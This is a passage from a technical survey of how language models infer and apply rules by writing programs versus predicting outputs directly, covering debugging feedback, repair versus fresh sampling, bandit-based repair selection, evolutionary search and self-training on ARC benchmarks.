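The benefit was smaller in an artificial language like MiniSCAN's, in which "lug" means blue and "bluf" means "repeat the last action twice". GPT-4-turbo correctly inferred the meanings of the colour words 68–92% of the time, but the meanings of the two repetition words only 6–23% of the time. Its own imperfect rules still helped it more than the true ones did. In translation to and from Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, most models inferred only 10–20% of the vocabulary correctly. In most cases, the vocabulary and grammar they inferred did not improve their translations.

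The experiments also compared each model's stated rules with its direct predictions. For GPT-3.5-turbo on the linear functions, finding the right function had almost no correlation (0.0013) with predicting the right output. A correct prediction is therefore poor evidence that a model can state the rule. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes similar results from other studies, but cautions that such studies often don't check whether only one rule fits the examples. If several do, a stated rule may be marked wrong even though it fits the examples equally well. This objection hardly applies to the linear functions, because two different points determine a line.

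### Programs and predictions solve different tasks

Li and colleagues compared program writing with direct prediction by training two copies of the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same problems. One copy learned to write the program behind the examples, and the other learned to predict the output grid. To create the problems, the researchers started with 100 hand-written solutions to ARC training tasks, each with code that generates new input grids, and used language models to recombine them into 100,000 new problems.

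They tested both on ARC's 400 public evaluation tasks, allowing two answers per task. The scores depended partly on which model had written the descriptions of the practice problems:

| Descriptions written by | Program writing | Direct prediction | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.07% | 13.50% | 19.50% |
| GPT-4 | 18.78% | 15.25% | 26.50% |

The two networks mostly solved different tasks. The scores in the first row imply that the overlap was at most about 5% of the 400 tasks. Because two networks can differ by luck, Li and colleagues trained many copies of each kind from different random starting points. Only copies of the same kind tended to solve the same tasks. Chance alone would produce such a pattern less than 0.4% of the time.

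Program writing did better on tasks that need precise computation or combine several concepts, while direct prediction did better on tasks that depend on fuzzier visual concepts. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains program writing's advantage by the way errors build up when one step of a rule uses the result of another, so both steps need to be exact. For example, a model that carries out each step correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would complete a 20-step calculation correctly only 36% of the time, while a correct program would do so every time. Counting, sorting, arithmetic and long simulations therefore suit code.

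Perceptual tasks often have few steps but involve categories that are hard to define. A program needs an exact test for where one overlapping shape ends and another begins, and a small mistake in that test can ruin the output. A network trained to predict grids can rely on overall resemblance instead. Direct prediction might also suit noisy examples, since it does not have to find one rule that reproduces every error, but Li and colleagues' practice problems contained no such errors.

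The combined system tries programs first and uses the direct prediction only if no program reproduces the given examples. Combining the two methods also worked best in the 2024 ARC competition. According to *ARC Prize 2024*, entries that used only one method scored around 40% at best, and all the top entries used both.

Li and colleagues sampled 2,048 programs per task to get the program-writing scores above. For direct prediction, they searched for the most likely outputs and kept only 20 partial candidates at a time. Program writing also gained more from better practice problems. Its score rose by almost eight points when GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, while the direct prediction score rose by less than two.

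### Tests on reasoning models

Newer reasoning models apply their own rules more reliably than the models discussed so far, which were released before 2025. O'Brien and colleagues compared models' wrong answers in altered arithmetic with the output of the programs made from their explanations. For GPT-5 and Qwen2.5 72B, with either one example or 512, the program gave the same wrong answer as the model in 92–99% of cases. This suggests that the models had usually applied a wrong rule correctly, so finding the rule was harder than applying it. However, the figure may overstate how consistently the models followed a general rule, because the explanations included the model's working for that particular question. When a model had guessed by analogy with a nearby example, the researchers accepted code that reproduced the guess.

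Models still made some errors when given the correct rule. GPT-5 got 16.3% of the questions wrong when the prompt stated the rule but included no examples. Qwen2.5 72B, which is not a reasoning model, had particular trouble converting results to another number base, which a few lines of Python can do exactly. It got only 43.6% of those questions right even when the prompt named the base.

Being able to run code doesn't always help, though. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three reasoning models 480 ConceptARC puzzles, with and without the option of running Python. The table shows the percentage of correct output grids.

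| Model | Text, no Python | Text, with Python | Images, no Python | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |

When the grids were given as text, all three models scored slightly lower with Python. Each score comes from a single run, so o3's difference of 1.5 points means little. ConceptARC puzzles are simple by design, so there is probably little exact computation for code to do. In more than 90% of the cases Beger and colleagues checked, the output grid followed the rule the model had stated, whether or not the answer was correct.

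Python helped o3 much more when the grids came as images than as text. The models often misjudged the size of a grid in a picture, and Python let them measure it with image-processing libraries. Much of the benefit therefore came from helping the model read the input, before it had any rule to apply. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) also found that simply replacing text grids with pictures lowered performance. It argues that images are better for recognising overall patterns, while text gives the precision needed to carry out a rule.

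Code was more useful on the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 to generate up to 29 answers for each held-out input. For eight of these, the model read the grids as text, explained a rule and wrote the output itself. For ten it did the same from images, and for eleven it wrote and ran code. The system stopped early when its first answers agreed, so 130 inputs, mostly harder ones, received the full set of answers.

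Code solved 18 inputs that text missed, and text solved seven that code missed. Code also solved 18 that images missed, and images solved 11 that code missed. The comparison slightly favours code, which had more attempts and let the models test and revise their programs before answering. Even so, seven inputs were solved only by code, six only by images and two only by text.

Two of Land's puzzles show the difference. In one, the solution traces the boundary of a structure. Code solved both held-out inputs, and none of the text or image attempts solved either. The other puzzle resembles a magnifying glass enlarging a small region. Seven of the ten image attempts solved it, compared with one of the eight text attempts and none of the eleven programs.

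Newer models still show a gap between knowing a rule and using it. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tests rule learning in text games. GPT-5.4-mini did better at answering questions about a game's rules than at acting on them, by 0.10 in one family of tasks and 0.27 in another, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some models also succeeded while giving almost no correct account of the rule, apparently by copying from earlier examples. A user therefore can't assume that a model's explanation and actions are both correct just because one of them is.

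### Choosing a method

Code is the safest choice when the output depends on exact counts, long calculations or several rules in sequence. It also makes sense when the same rule has to handle many inputs, because a finished program can process thousands of them with almost no compute, while a model needs a new call for each and may make a mistake on any of them.

Letting the model apply the rule is reasonable when the inputs are few and small, or when the rule is easy to describe but hard to program. *ARCANA* (2026), which introduces a set of abstract puzzles, runs its rules as code but reports that some are hard to write that way. For such rules, a capable reasoning model with a clear description may do better than a rough program. A user can check whether the model applies a rule reliably by withholding one example, asking the model to apply the rule to its input several times, and comparing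 the answers with the known output.

Direct prediction is most useful as a fallback when no program passes the examples, or as extra evidence when several do. In *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025), for example, the harness runs several candidate programs on a new input, and a language model predicts which of their outputs is correct, so it doesn't have to compute the output itself.

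A harness can also let the model decide whether to run a rule as code. *Tycho* (2026), a system for playing the ARC-AGI-3 games, lets the model write a program that simulates the game but does not require one when direct reasoning is enough. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) compares agents that must maintain such a program with agents that describe the game in words and run short pieces of code when they need to.

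If someone has to check the rule or reuse it later, the system should produce a program even if the model can answer correctly without one. A direct prediction leaves no rule to examine. A rule in words is readable, but the model may interpret it differently the next time or give an answer that does not follow from it. With a program, a person can inspect the exact conditions that determine the output. In the doubled-shape task from the previous section, they could see whether the code depends on the shape's colour, then run it on a new colour to check.

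## Debugging a program that fails an example

A program that fails a given example may need only a small change to be correct, so most versions of the loop have the model try to repair it. The harness needs rules for what to show the model about the failure and for whether the next model call should repair this program or write a new one.

### What the model can be shown

In the list puzzle from the first section, [5, 2, 8] gives [5, 8] and [7, 1, 9, 4] gives [7, 9, 4]. Suppose the model proposes "keep numbers of at least 5". Its program passes the first example and fails the second. The harness can report the failure in several ways, listed here roughly from the least informative to the most:

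| Feedback | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | The program is wrong |
| Exception | Nothing, because the program didn't crash |
| Failing input with both outputs | [7, 1, 9, 4] gave [7, 9], expected [7, 9, 4] |
| Item-by-item difference | The third item, 4, is missing |
| Execution trace | 7 ≥ 5, keep; 1 < 5, drop; 9 ≥ 5, keep; 4 < 5, drop |
| The model's own account of the fault | "The threshold is too high" |

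When a program crashes, the exception usually gives the line and the type of error. Showing where the expected and actual outputs differ adds little for a short list but helps a lot with grids, where two 900-cell outputs may differ in only three cells.

Ordinary software can produce every row of the table except the last, the model's own account, which adds an interpretation that may be wrong. A threshold that is too high would explain the missing 4, but so would a rule that depends on position rather than size.

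### A coding fault or a wrong hypothesis

If the model lowers the threshold to "greater than 2", the program passes both examples. But if the setter meant "delete the second item", the program is still wrong, and the harness no longer detects the error. For the held-out input [6, 3, 1], the program returns [6, 3] instead of [6, 1]. The examples don't determine the new threshold either, since "at least 4" also passes both but returns [6] for the held-out input. And because the model used the second example to choose the threshold, passing that example is now weaker evidence for the rule.

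A program can also fail because of a coding fault. Suppose the hypothesis is "remove the smallest number", but a bug makes the program treat the last number in any list as the smallest. It returns [5, 2] and [7, 1, 9]. This program fails both examples, so it looks worse than the threshold program, but fixing one function would make it implement the hypothesis exactly.

One way to tell these cases apart is to apply the rule, as stated in words, to the failing input. "Remove the smallest number" gives [7, 9, 4], which is the expected output, so the fault is in the code, and the model should keep the rule and repair the program. "Keep numbers of at least 5" gives [7, 9], the same wrong answer as the program, so the rule is wrong, and the model should propose new rules and write programs for them. If the rule is too vague to give any output, the model should rewrite it before changing the code.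 The model can apply the rule itself, although it may make mistakes on rules with many steps.

Sometimes a wrong hypothesis needs only a small change. The model should still state the changed rule in words and treat it as a new hypothesis, without favoring it over rivals such as "delete the second item". It is a bad sign if the change is a special exception for the failing example, which GPT-4 tended to add in the experiments by Qiu and colleagues.

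Most research on repair uses ordinary programming tasks, where the model is given a written description of what the program should do. In program induction, the model has only the examples, so wrong hypotheses are probably more common and a repaired program that passes them is less likely to be right. Repair may therefore work less well in program induction than this research suggests.

### How much execution feedback helps

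*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared several kinds of feedback. In its method, Self-Debug, a model writes a program, receives feedback and revises it, for up to ten turns. In one task, models translated 560 C++ functions into Python and could see all ten tests for each function. In another, MBPP, they wrote 500 short Python programs from descriptions and could see one test for each, while two more stayed hidden until the final scoring. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by GPT-4 and by Codex, an older OpenAI model for writing code.

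| Feedback | Translation, Codex | Translation, GPT-4 | MBPP, Codex | MBPP, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debugging | 80.4 | 77.3 | 61.4 | 72.8 |
| Only whether the program was right | 89.3 | 80.9 | 68.2 | 78.8 |
| Test results | 91.6 | 88.8 | 69.4 | 80.6 |
| Test results and the model's explanation of its code | 92.5 | 90.4 | 69.8 | 80.4 |
| Test results and a trace written by the model | 87.9 | 89.5 | 70.8 | 80.2 |

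Test results improved all four scores, GPT-4's translation score the most. The model's explanations added at most 1.6 points. The traces had mixed effects, possibly because the model wrote them by predicting what the program would do, and its predictions could be wrong. When Chen and colleagues removed execution, GPT-4 had to judge its own translations, and its best score was 78.4%, barely above its score without debugging. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to be overconfident in their first programs.

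Self-Debug mostly fixed small mistakes. On these two tests, 60% to 70% of its successful repairs corrected a program that ran but gave the wrong output, usually when the code was already very close to correct. On MBPP, more than 10% of the first programs needed only a change to the order or type of a function's arguments.

Part of the improvement came from having more attempts. When Codex started with one program per problem, debugging with test results raised its MBPP score by 8 points. When Codex wrote ten programs and the harness chose one by running them, the score was 72.2% before debugging, and debugging added only 3 points.

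### Repair compared with fresh samples

A fair test of repair gives the same budget to fresh samples. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, did this by counting every program a model wrote, whether it was a first attempt or a repair. On 300 problems from APPS, a set of programming challenges, they compared GPT-4's results with those from an equal number of independent samples:

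| First attempts | Repairs of each | Total programs | Success rate relative to fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 1.05 times |
| 2 | 10 | 22 | 0.97 times |

Olausson and colleagues found that spending the budget on varied first attempts worked better than repairing a few programs many times, probably because varied attempts are more likely to include a program that is close to correct. GPT-4's largest relative gain from repair was 8%. GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing on the full set, but up to 34% on the hardest problems. The overall pattern was the same when they compared the methods by the number of tokens used.

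Researchers suspected that models were bad at explaining what was wrong with their own code. To test this, they asked 16 people to write feedback on 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, two people per program. GPT-4 then tried to repair the programs using either its own feedback or the human feedback. The share of successful repairs rose from 33.3% to 52.6% with human feedback, and from 3.7% to 14.7% on the hardest problems. GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the human ones. The people were also somewhat more likely to suggest a large change, and only they ever said they were unsure.

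These experiments counted a program as correct if it passed all the tests, and the model could receive feedback from any of those tests. The experiments therefore measured how often repair produces a passing program, but could not detect a repair that made a program pass while leaving its rule wrong.

Newer results depend on the model. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that fresh samples beat repair for code models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. A repair prompt tells the model about the failure but also shows it a wrong program, and the paper separates these two effects. In one condition, the model sees its failed program and is told only that the program is incorrect. In another, it also sees the failing input with the expected and actual outputs.

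*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) compared up to five rounds of writing and repair with five fresh samples on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did slightly better with fresh samples, solving 79.9% of the problems against 76.8% with repair. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout did slightly better with repair, and Qwen3 32B did equally well with both. No difference was larger than six problems. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the repair runs used a temperature of 0 and the fresh samples used 0.8.

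Repair used 11–54% fewer tokens than fresh sampling, but the comparison is unfair to fresh sampling. The repair runs stopped as soon as a program passed, while the fresh-sampling runs always drew five samples. A harness that can test programs could stop sampling early too.

### Choosing which program to repair

After a few rounds, the harness has many failed programs it could try to repair. If it always chooses the one that passes the most examples, it can waste the whole budget on a program that repeated repairs never fix. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*, treat the choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler must choose between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay more. In program repair, the machines are the failed programs and each play is a repair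 attempt.

Their method, REx, gives every program a probability distribution for the chance θ that its next repair will succeed:

θ ~ Beta(1 + C × h, 1 + C × (1 − h) + N)

A Beta distribution covers the numbers between 0 and 1. Here h is the fraction of given examples the program passes, N is the number of failed attempts to repair it, and C controls how much h matters. Tang and colleagues found that C = 20 worked well across their harder tests. Before each call, REx draws a random value of θ for every program and repairs the program with the highest value. The repaired program then joins the pool. This selection rule is called Thompson sampling, and the whole algorithm takes about ten lines of Python.

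The average value of θ is (1 + C × h) / (2 + C + N). (The paper prints 2C in the denominator, but C is correct for this distribution.) With C = 20, a program that passes three of four examples starts with an average of 16/22, or 0.73, and one that passes one of four starts with 0.27. The first program's average falls below the second's after 37 failed repairs. Because the draws are random, REx will usually try the weaker program well before then.

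REx also includes an empty program, and "repairing" it means writing a new program from scratch. The empty program's average starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/(2 + N) after N fresh starts. A program that fails every example starts at 1/22, so REx is more likely to start fresh than to repair such a program until it has made 20 fresh starts.

The best rival methods needed 1.1 to 1.6 times as many model calls as REx on 40 ARC tasks and about twice as many on the hardest APPS problems. REx did not reduce the number of calls on the easiest APPS problems, and with a large budget it solved only modestly more tasks than the alternatives. Tang and colleagues expect better models to help more than better search on the hardest tasks.

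The score h can also be misleading. "Keep numbers of at least 5" passes one of the two list examples, so its average starts at 0.5. The faulty program for "remove the smallest number" passes neither and starts at 0.045, even though its hypothesis is better if the setter meant that rule. *Make Every Expansion Count* (2026) describes a successor, CodeTriage, that learns to choose among proposed repairs based on the state of the failed program and the content of each proposed edit, rather than the pass rate alone.

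### Finding the faulty step

Comparing expected and actual outputs shows that a program is wrong, but not where. Abduction-Based Procedural Refinement, a method from 2026, looks for the error with algorithmic debugging, a technique that Ehud Shapiro described in 1982. The model writes its program as logical rules in the language Prolog, which answers a query by repeatedly breaking it into smaller goals. The harness runs the program inside a special interpreter that records these goals as a tree, with the input and output of each step. The tree records what the program actually did, unlike the traces in Self-Debug.

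For the faulty "remove the smallest number" program, a simplified tree might look like this:

```
remove_smallest([7, 1, 9, 4]) gives [7, 1, 9]     wrong
  smallest([7, 1, 9, 4]) gives 4                  wrong
    smallest([1, 9, 4]) gives 4                   wrong
      smallest([9, 4]) gives 4                    right
  delete(4, [7, 1, 9, 4]) gives [7, 1, 9]         right
```

The search starts at the top. If a step's output is right, the model can skip everything below it. If the output is wrong, the model checks the steps directly below. The fault is in a step whose output is wrong even though every step directly below it is right. Here, `delete` correctly removed the number it was given. The fault is in `smallest([1, 9, 4])`, which received the correct answer for [9, 4] from the step below but never compared it with 1.

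The examples give the correct output only for the top step. The harness has the model judge the others, so the result depends on what the model thinks each step should do. In a tree for "keep numbers of at least 5", every comparison would be right, since 4 is less than 5, so the search would stop at the top step, which is the rule itself. The tree cannot show whether to lower the threshold or give up on thresholds, but it does show that the smaller steps work.

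In one ARC-AGI-2 task, the output had to repeat a shape once for each marker in the input. The model's first program based the spacing of the copies on the markers' positions. Its second program used a different rule, counting the markers and placing that many copies side by side, one cell apart.

The main test used the 120 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2 and allowed two answers per task. The harness ran eight searches in parallel, each with one initial program and up to nine repairs. A vote then selected the two final programs. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

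| Model | No repair | Repair with execution feedback | Repair with feedback and trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.03 | 49.17 | 56.67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.11 | 43.33 | 53.33 |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 8.33 | not reported | 30.00 |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning | 85.00 | not reported | 98.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.75 | not reported | 5.00 |

The last two columns give the clearest evidence for the trees, which added 7.5 points (nine tasks) for Gemini 3 Flash and 10 points (twelve tasks) for Gemini 3 Pro. Across repeated runs of the full method, scores had standard deviations of only 0.59 and 1.05 points for these models, so luck probably does not explain the difference. The gain from execution feedback alone is harder to interpret, because the model could write up to ten programs per search instead of one, and the comparison has no condition in which it writes up to ten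 programs from scratch.

The trees may also have helped on ARC-AGI-2 partly by making up for the use of Prolog, which models write less well than Python. All the ARC-AGI-2 programs were in Prolog, but another experiment included Python. On 500 pattern-completion puzzles, the model Qwen3-Coder got 39.6% right in Prolog with execution feedback, 88.6% when the trees were added, and 81.6% in Python with execution feedback alone. On a second set of 500, the figures were 34.0%, 93.6% and 88.6%. The trees therefore added about 50 to 60 points in Prolog, but Prolog with the trees beat Python by only 5 to 7.

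The success of repair also depended heavily on the starting program. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its score only from 3.75% to 5.00% by repairing its own programs, but repairing Gemini 3 Pro's programs with the same method raised the score from 27.92% to 42.92%. Claude could evidently fix many programs that it could not have written, if the initial rule was good enough.

### When to repair and when to start again

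Arimbur found that models repaired crashes more often than wrong outputs on HumanEval. They fixed about 77% of name errors, such as a reference to an undefined variable, and 66% of syntax errors, but only 45% of programs that ran and gave a wrong output. The error messages for wrong outputs contained little about what the program had computed, so showing the model the actual output might improve the repair rate for these programs.

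When a program runs but gives a wrong output, checking whether the stated rule gives the expected output is a better guide to whether the code is worth repairing than counting the examples passed. If the rule gives the expected output, the code is worth repairing. Asking the model to find the cause of the error before changing the code may help. In Arimbur's tests, Llama 3.3 70B gained 12.2 points from two rounds of repair with a prompt that asked for this and 6.7 with a minimal prompt, although its scores before any repair varied by three points between runs.

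Two rounds of debugging are usually enough. In Arimbur's tests, they produced 76–95% of the total gain from four rounds, and most of Self-Debug's successful repairs took no more than three turns. In Hypothesis Search, most of the benefit came from the first round of feedback. Later repairs occasionally succeed, so a harness with budget left can sometimes return to an old program, as REx does.

If the rule gives the wrong output, or two repairs have failed, starting over is usually better than repairing the program. The new prompt should leave out the failed program, and the temperature must be above 0. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* found that at 0 the model returned exactly the same program each time. A short list of rejected rules, in words, may also make the model less likely to propose them again.

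With a limit of 20 programs, a sensible default for a capable model is to write one program for each of ten different hypotheses and repair each program once. A small model may do better with 20 fresh attempts and no repairs.

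## Searching with many samples, evolution and training on past attempts

A harness that can generate thousands of programs for each task, instead of 20, can sample much more widely, keep improving its best candidates over many rounds, or train the model on earlier attempts. In their report on the 2025 ARC contest, Chollet and colleagues treat all of these as refinement loops. The loop can improve a program, a rule in English or the network's weights, using feedback from the given examples in each case.

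### Thousands of samples and one round of revision

GPT-4o scored only about 5% on ARC-AGI-1 without a search, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Greenblatt (2024) describes how the same model reached 50% by writing about 8,000 Python programs per task:

1. The harness shows GPT-4o each grid as an image and in several text formats, which list the connected shapes in the grid and, in some prompts, the cells that differ between input and output.
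2. GPT-4o reasons about the rule, then about how to code it, and writes a program. The prompt includes hand-written examples of this reasoning and is about 30,000 tokens long. The harness repeats this step 5,120 times, using four versions of the prompt.
3. If fewer than 32 programs pass every given example, the harness picks the 12 failed programs that came closest. GPT-4o sees what each one produced beside the expected grids and writes 3,040 revisions in total. The closest program gets 384 of them, and each later one gets about a quarter fewer than the one before.
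4. The passing programs vote on the output for the held-out input, and the harness submits the three most popular answers.

Greenblatt tested this on 100 of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks, after tuning the prompts on other tasks. The score was 48% with two answers allowed per task, as in the later contests.

| Programs per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 1,024 with the simplest prompt | 25% |
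| 1,024 with the best prompt | 30% |
| 2,048 with the best prompt | 34% |
| 5,120 with all four prompts | 37% |
| The same 5,120 and 3,040 revisions | 50% |

Accuracy rose by about three percentage points each time the number of samples doubled. At that rate, using the last 3,040 calls for fresh samples would have added about two points, while revision added 13. Greenblatt estimates that the best prompt would need 100,000 samples per task to reach 50% accuracy without revision.

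Repair helped much more here than Olausson and colleagues found it did on ordinary programming problems. GPT-4o very often made off-by-one errors when handling grids, so many of its failed programs were probably almost right. The harness also tried hundreds of revisions of the most promising ones, while most repair experiments try only a handful.

Greenblatt's harness finds the programs closest to correct by counting wrong cells. REx, the selection method from the previous section, uses the fraction of examples passed, which allows only four possible scores when there are three examples. A program that gets three cells wrong in a 900-cell grid fails the example, as does one that gets most cells wrong, but counting cells ranks the first far higher. Counting cells can mislead when the rule changes only a few of them, because a program that returns the input unchanged looks nearly correct. The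 harness therefore rejects any answer identical to the held-out input. It also avoids picking programs that are too similar to each other.

Greenblatt spent about $40,000 on API calls, including a lot of inefficient development work. The reported runs covered 200 tasks, 100 of them from the easier public training set, so they cost less than $200 a task on average. Every task got the same number of first attempts, and Greenblatt estimates that stopping early on the easy tasks would have saved 25–35%.

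The public tasks are on GitHub, so GPT-4o may have seen them in training. ARC Prize reports that a smaller version of the method, using 2,048 programs per task, scored 43% on its public leaderboard. In replies on Redwood Research's blog, Greenblatt cited the results on a newer set of unpublished tasks as evidence that leakage was not a serious problem, and reported that an updated version reached 36% with only about 256 samples per task.

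### Evolving rules and programs

Greenblatt's harness revises each chosen program in a single round. An evolutionary search repeats the cycle, so a revised program can become a parent, a candidate from which the model writes the next versions. Berman's *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes an early system of this kind. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote Python functions, and the harness tested them on the given examples and put the best performers into the prompts for the next batch. The system scored 53.6% on the ARC-AGI-1 public leaderboard, ten points more than Greenblatt's entry. The two systems used different models, so evolution may not account for the whole gain.

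Berman's 2025 system evolves rules in English instead. Chollet and colleagues describe two alternating phases. In the exploration phase, the model generates many candidate rules. In the verification phase, the harness checks them against the given examples and turns the results into feedback for the next round. The phases repeat until a rule gives the right output for every example.

In the list puzzle, "keep numbers of at least 5" would be chosen as a parent before "reverse the list", because it passes one example and "reverse the list" passes neither. If the model then lowers the threshold to "greater than 2", the rule passes both examples and the search stops, even if it is not the intended rule.

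A language model has to apply each English rule to the examples before the harness can score it. This makes the scores less reliable, because the model could misapply a correct rule and give it a low score that removes it from the set of parents. Newer models make fewer such errors, which may be why evolving English rules became practical.

Pang's system, from the same contest, follows a similar cycle in Python and builds a library of reusable code as it goes. DreamCoder also builds a growing library, but in Pang's system a language model writes the programs. Every ARC task has a different rule, so a complete program is unlikely to solve a second task, but a function that finds the separate objects in a grid could be useful in dozens. A comparison in *ARCANA* implies that a system based on the model Grok-4, which appears to be Pang's, scored 26% on ARC-AGI-2.

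Evolution can also work without a language model or any other neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, which evolves programs to find the one that best compresses the examples, meaning a short program that fits them closely. Hand-written pattern detectors guide which pieces it tries. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2 using 30 seconds of CPU time per task, which costs about $0.000035. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

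### Training a model on its failed programs

*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) describes SOAR, a system that uses failed programs, which a search normally discards, to train the model that wrote them. The key step is relabelling, which replaces a task's original outputs with the program's own outputs. This produces a new task with a known solution, and any program that runs can supply one. For example, "keep numbers of at least 5" fails the list puzzle because it turns [7, 1, 9, 4] into [7, 9], but it correctly solves a different puzzle in which [5, 2, 8] gives [5, 8] and [7, 1, 9, 4] gives [7, 9].

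SOAR repeats the following steps on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1:

1. The model writes 3,000 programs for each task. REx then chooses which failed ones to repair, and the model writes 3,000 repairs.
2. The harness relabels the programs and keeps up to 50 per task, half from the most accurate and half from the least accurate.
3. It also collects up to 50 successful repairs per task, each pairing a wrong program with the corrected version.
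4. Pourcel and colleagues fine-tune the original model on both collections, which means training it further on them. The resulting model runs the next search.

They did this for four rounds with each of five open models. They then pooled the programs from all models and rounds, removed near-duplicates and fine-tuned each original model on a selection. Finally, they ran two more rounds on the 400 public evaluation tasks. The harness had no correct answers for the held-out inputs in these tasks, so it chose programs by how well they fitted the given examples, then relabelled them.

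The table shows the percentage of evaluation tasks each model solved, with two answers allowed per task. Every model wrote 6,000 programs per task, and half of these were repairs in every column after the first. The own-attempts column comes from training on a selection of the model's own programs after fewer rounds.

| Model | No training, fresh samples only | No training, with repairs | Trained on own attempts | Trained on pooled attempts | After two rounds on evaluation tasks |
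|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.63 | 14.25 | 19.9 | 33.0 | 36.25 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 12.63 | 19.87 | 24.5 | 39.1 | 42.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 12.88 | 25.25 | 28.0 | 41.1 | 44.38 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 18.50 | 25.62 | 34.6 | 39.8 | 44.88 |
| Mistral Large 2 (123B) | 19.75 | 26.25 | 28.5 | 40.1 | 45.50 |

The first two columns support Greenblatt's result on revision. With the total number of programs fixed, using half of them for repairs raised scores by 6.5 to 12.4 points.

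Training helped every model, and the 7B model ended up well ahead of an untrained model more than ten times its size. Training on its own attempts raised the 7B model's score by less than six points, and the pooled data, which includes programs from the larger models, added another 13. Training a small model on the output of larger ones is a more familiar method than self-improvement. The Qwen2.5 72B model gained more from its own attempts (nine points) than from the pool (five). Self-training can therefore help, but its effect on new tasks varied a lot.

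Scores on the training tasks rose much more, by 19 to 27 points over the four rounds. These gains are weaker evidence of how the method would work on new puzzles, because the models trained on these tasks and the harness used the tasks' correct answers to pick out successful programs.

Pourcel and colleagues also tested which training data helped the 14B model. Without training, the model solved 29.3% of the training tasks with 3,000 samples. Training only on programs that had solved their task raised this to 34.7%. Relabelling the best and worst programs raised it to 36.5%, about seven more tasks, but relabelling randomly chosen programs gave only 32.4%. Learning to repair programs made a bigger difference. When an untrained model wrote the first programs, using a trained model instead of an untrained one to repair them raised the score from 34.8% to 42.9%.

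Fine-tuning takes far less computation than the search, about 5% of the total in a round of SOAR. To match the total computation of one round, Pourcel and colleagues let the 7B model generate 12,600 programs per task without fine-tuning. It stopped improving after about 5,200 programs, and the fine-tuned model still did far better.

The highest score, 52%, came from pooling the programs of all five trained models and choosing answers by vote. The final round alone contributed 30,000 programs per task. (The report on the 2025 contest gives 52% as the improvement, but it is the final score.) At least one program gave the right answer for 57.25% of the tasks, so voting failed to select an available correct answer on about 5% of tasks. Li and colleagues' program-writing model had reached 38% with 20,000 programs per task, but its training data started from human-written solutions, which SOAR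 does not need.

Training can also reduce the variety of programs a model tries. Over successive rounds, SOAR's programs for solved tasks became more alike. On unsolved tasks, variety dropped after the first round and then held steady, possibly because relabelling keeps unusual programs in the training data. The gains still shrank over time, and Pourcel and colleagues suspect a lack of variety is one reason.

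### Coding agents in the 2026 contest

In all of these systems, fixed code controls when the model samples, tests and repairs, whereas a coding agent makes those decisions itself. It can write a program, run it and, based on the result, inspect a grid more closely, fix the code or try another rule.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a contest entry in which several agents work on the same task independently, each writing and testing programs in its own workspace. A refiner then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate outputs. Keeping the agents apart should make them less likely to settle on the same wrong rule, and the refiner can compare their reasoning, which a simple vote can't do. But because the refiner revises outputs, the grid it submits may not exactly match any program's output.

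The contest allowed twelve hours on four L4 graphics processors, with no internet access. Frieder used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters. It needs about 350 GB of memory at the usual 16 bits per parameter, but four L4s have 96 GB in total. Frieder removed some of the model's specialised sub-networks, stored the others at three bits per parameter, and trained the compressed model to recover lost accuracy. The harness also recorded the agents' work for further training, an idea close to SOAR's, and one of the selected submissions used weights trained on these records with reinforcement learning. Frieder attributes the performance to the combination of many such choices.

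The system's highest score on ARC-AGI-2 was 87.22% on the public leaderboard. NVARC, the NVIDIA team that won the 2025 contest, had scored 24.03%, but on different tasks. Chollet and colleagues explain in the 2025 contest rules that the public leaderboard showed scores on one of the two hidden sets, called "semi-private", while the other, the private set, decided the winners. The private score is the better measure because teams see their leaderboard score after each submission and can keep whichever version happened to do best there.

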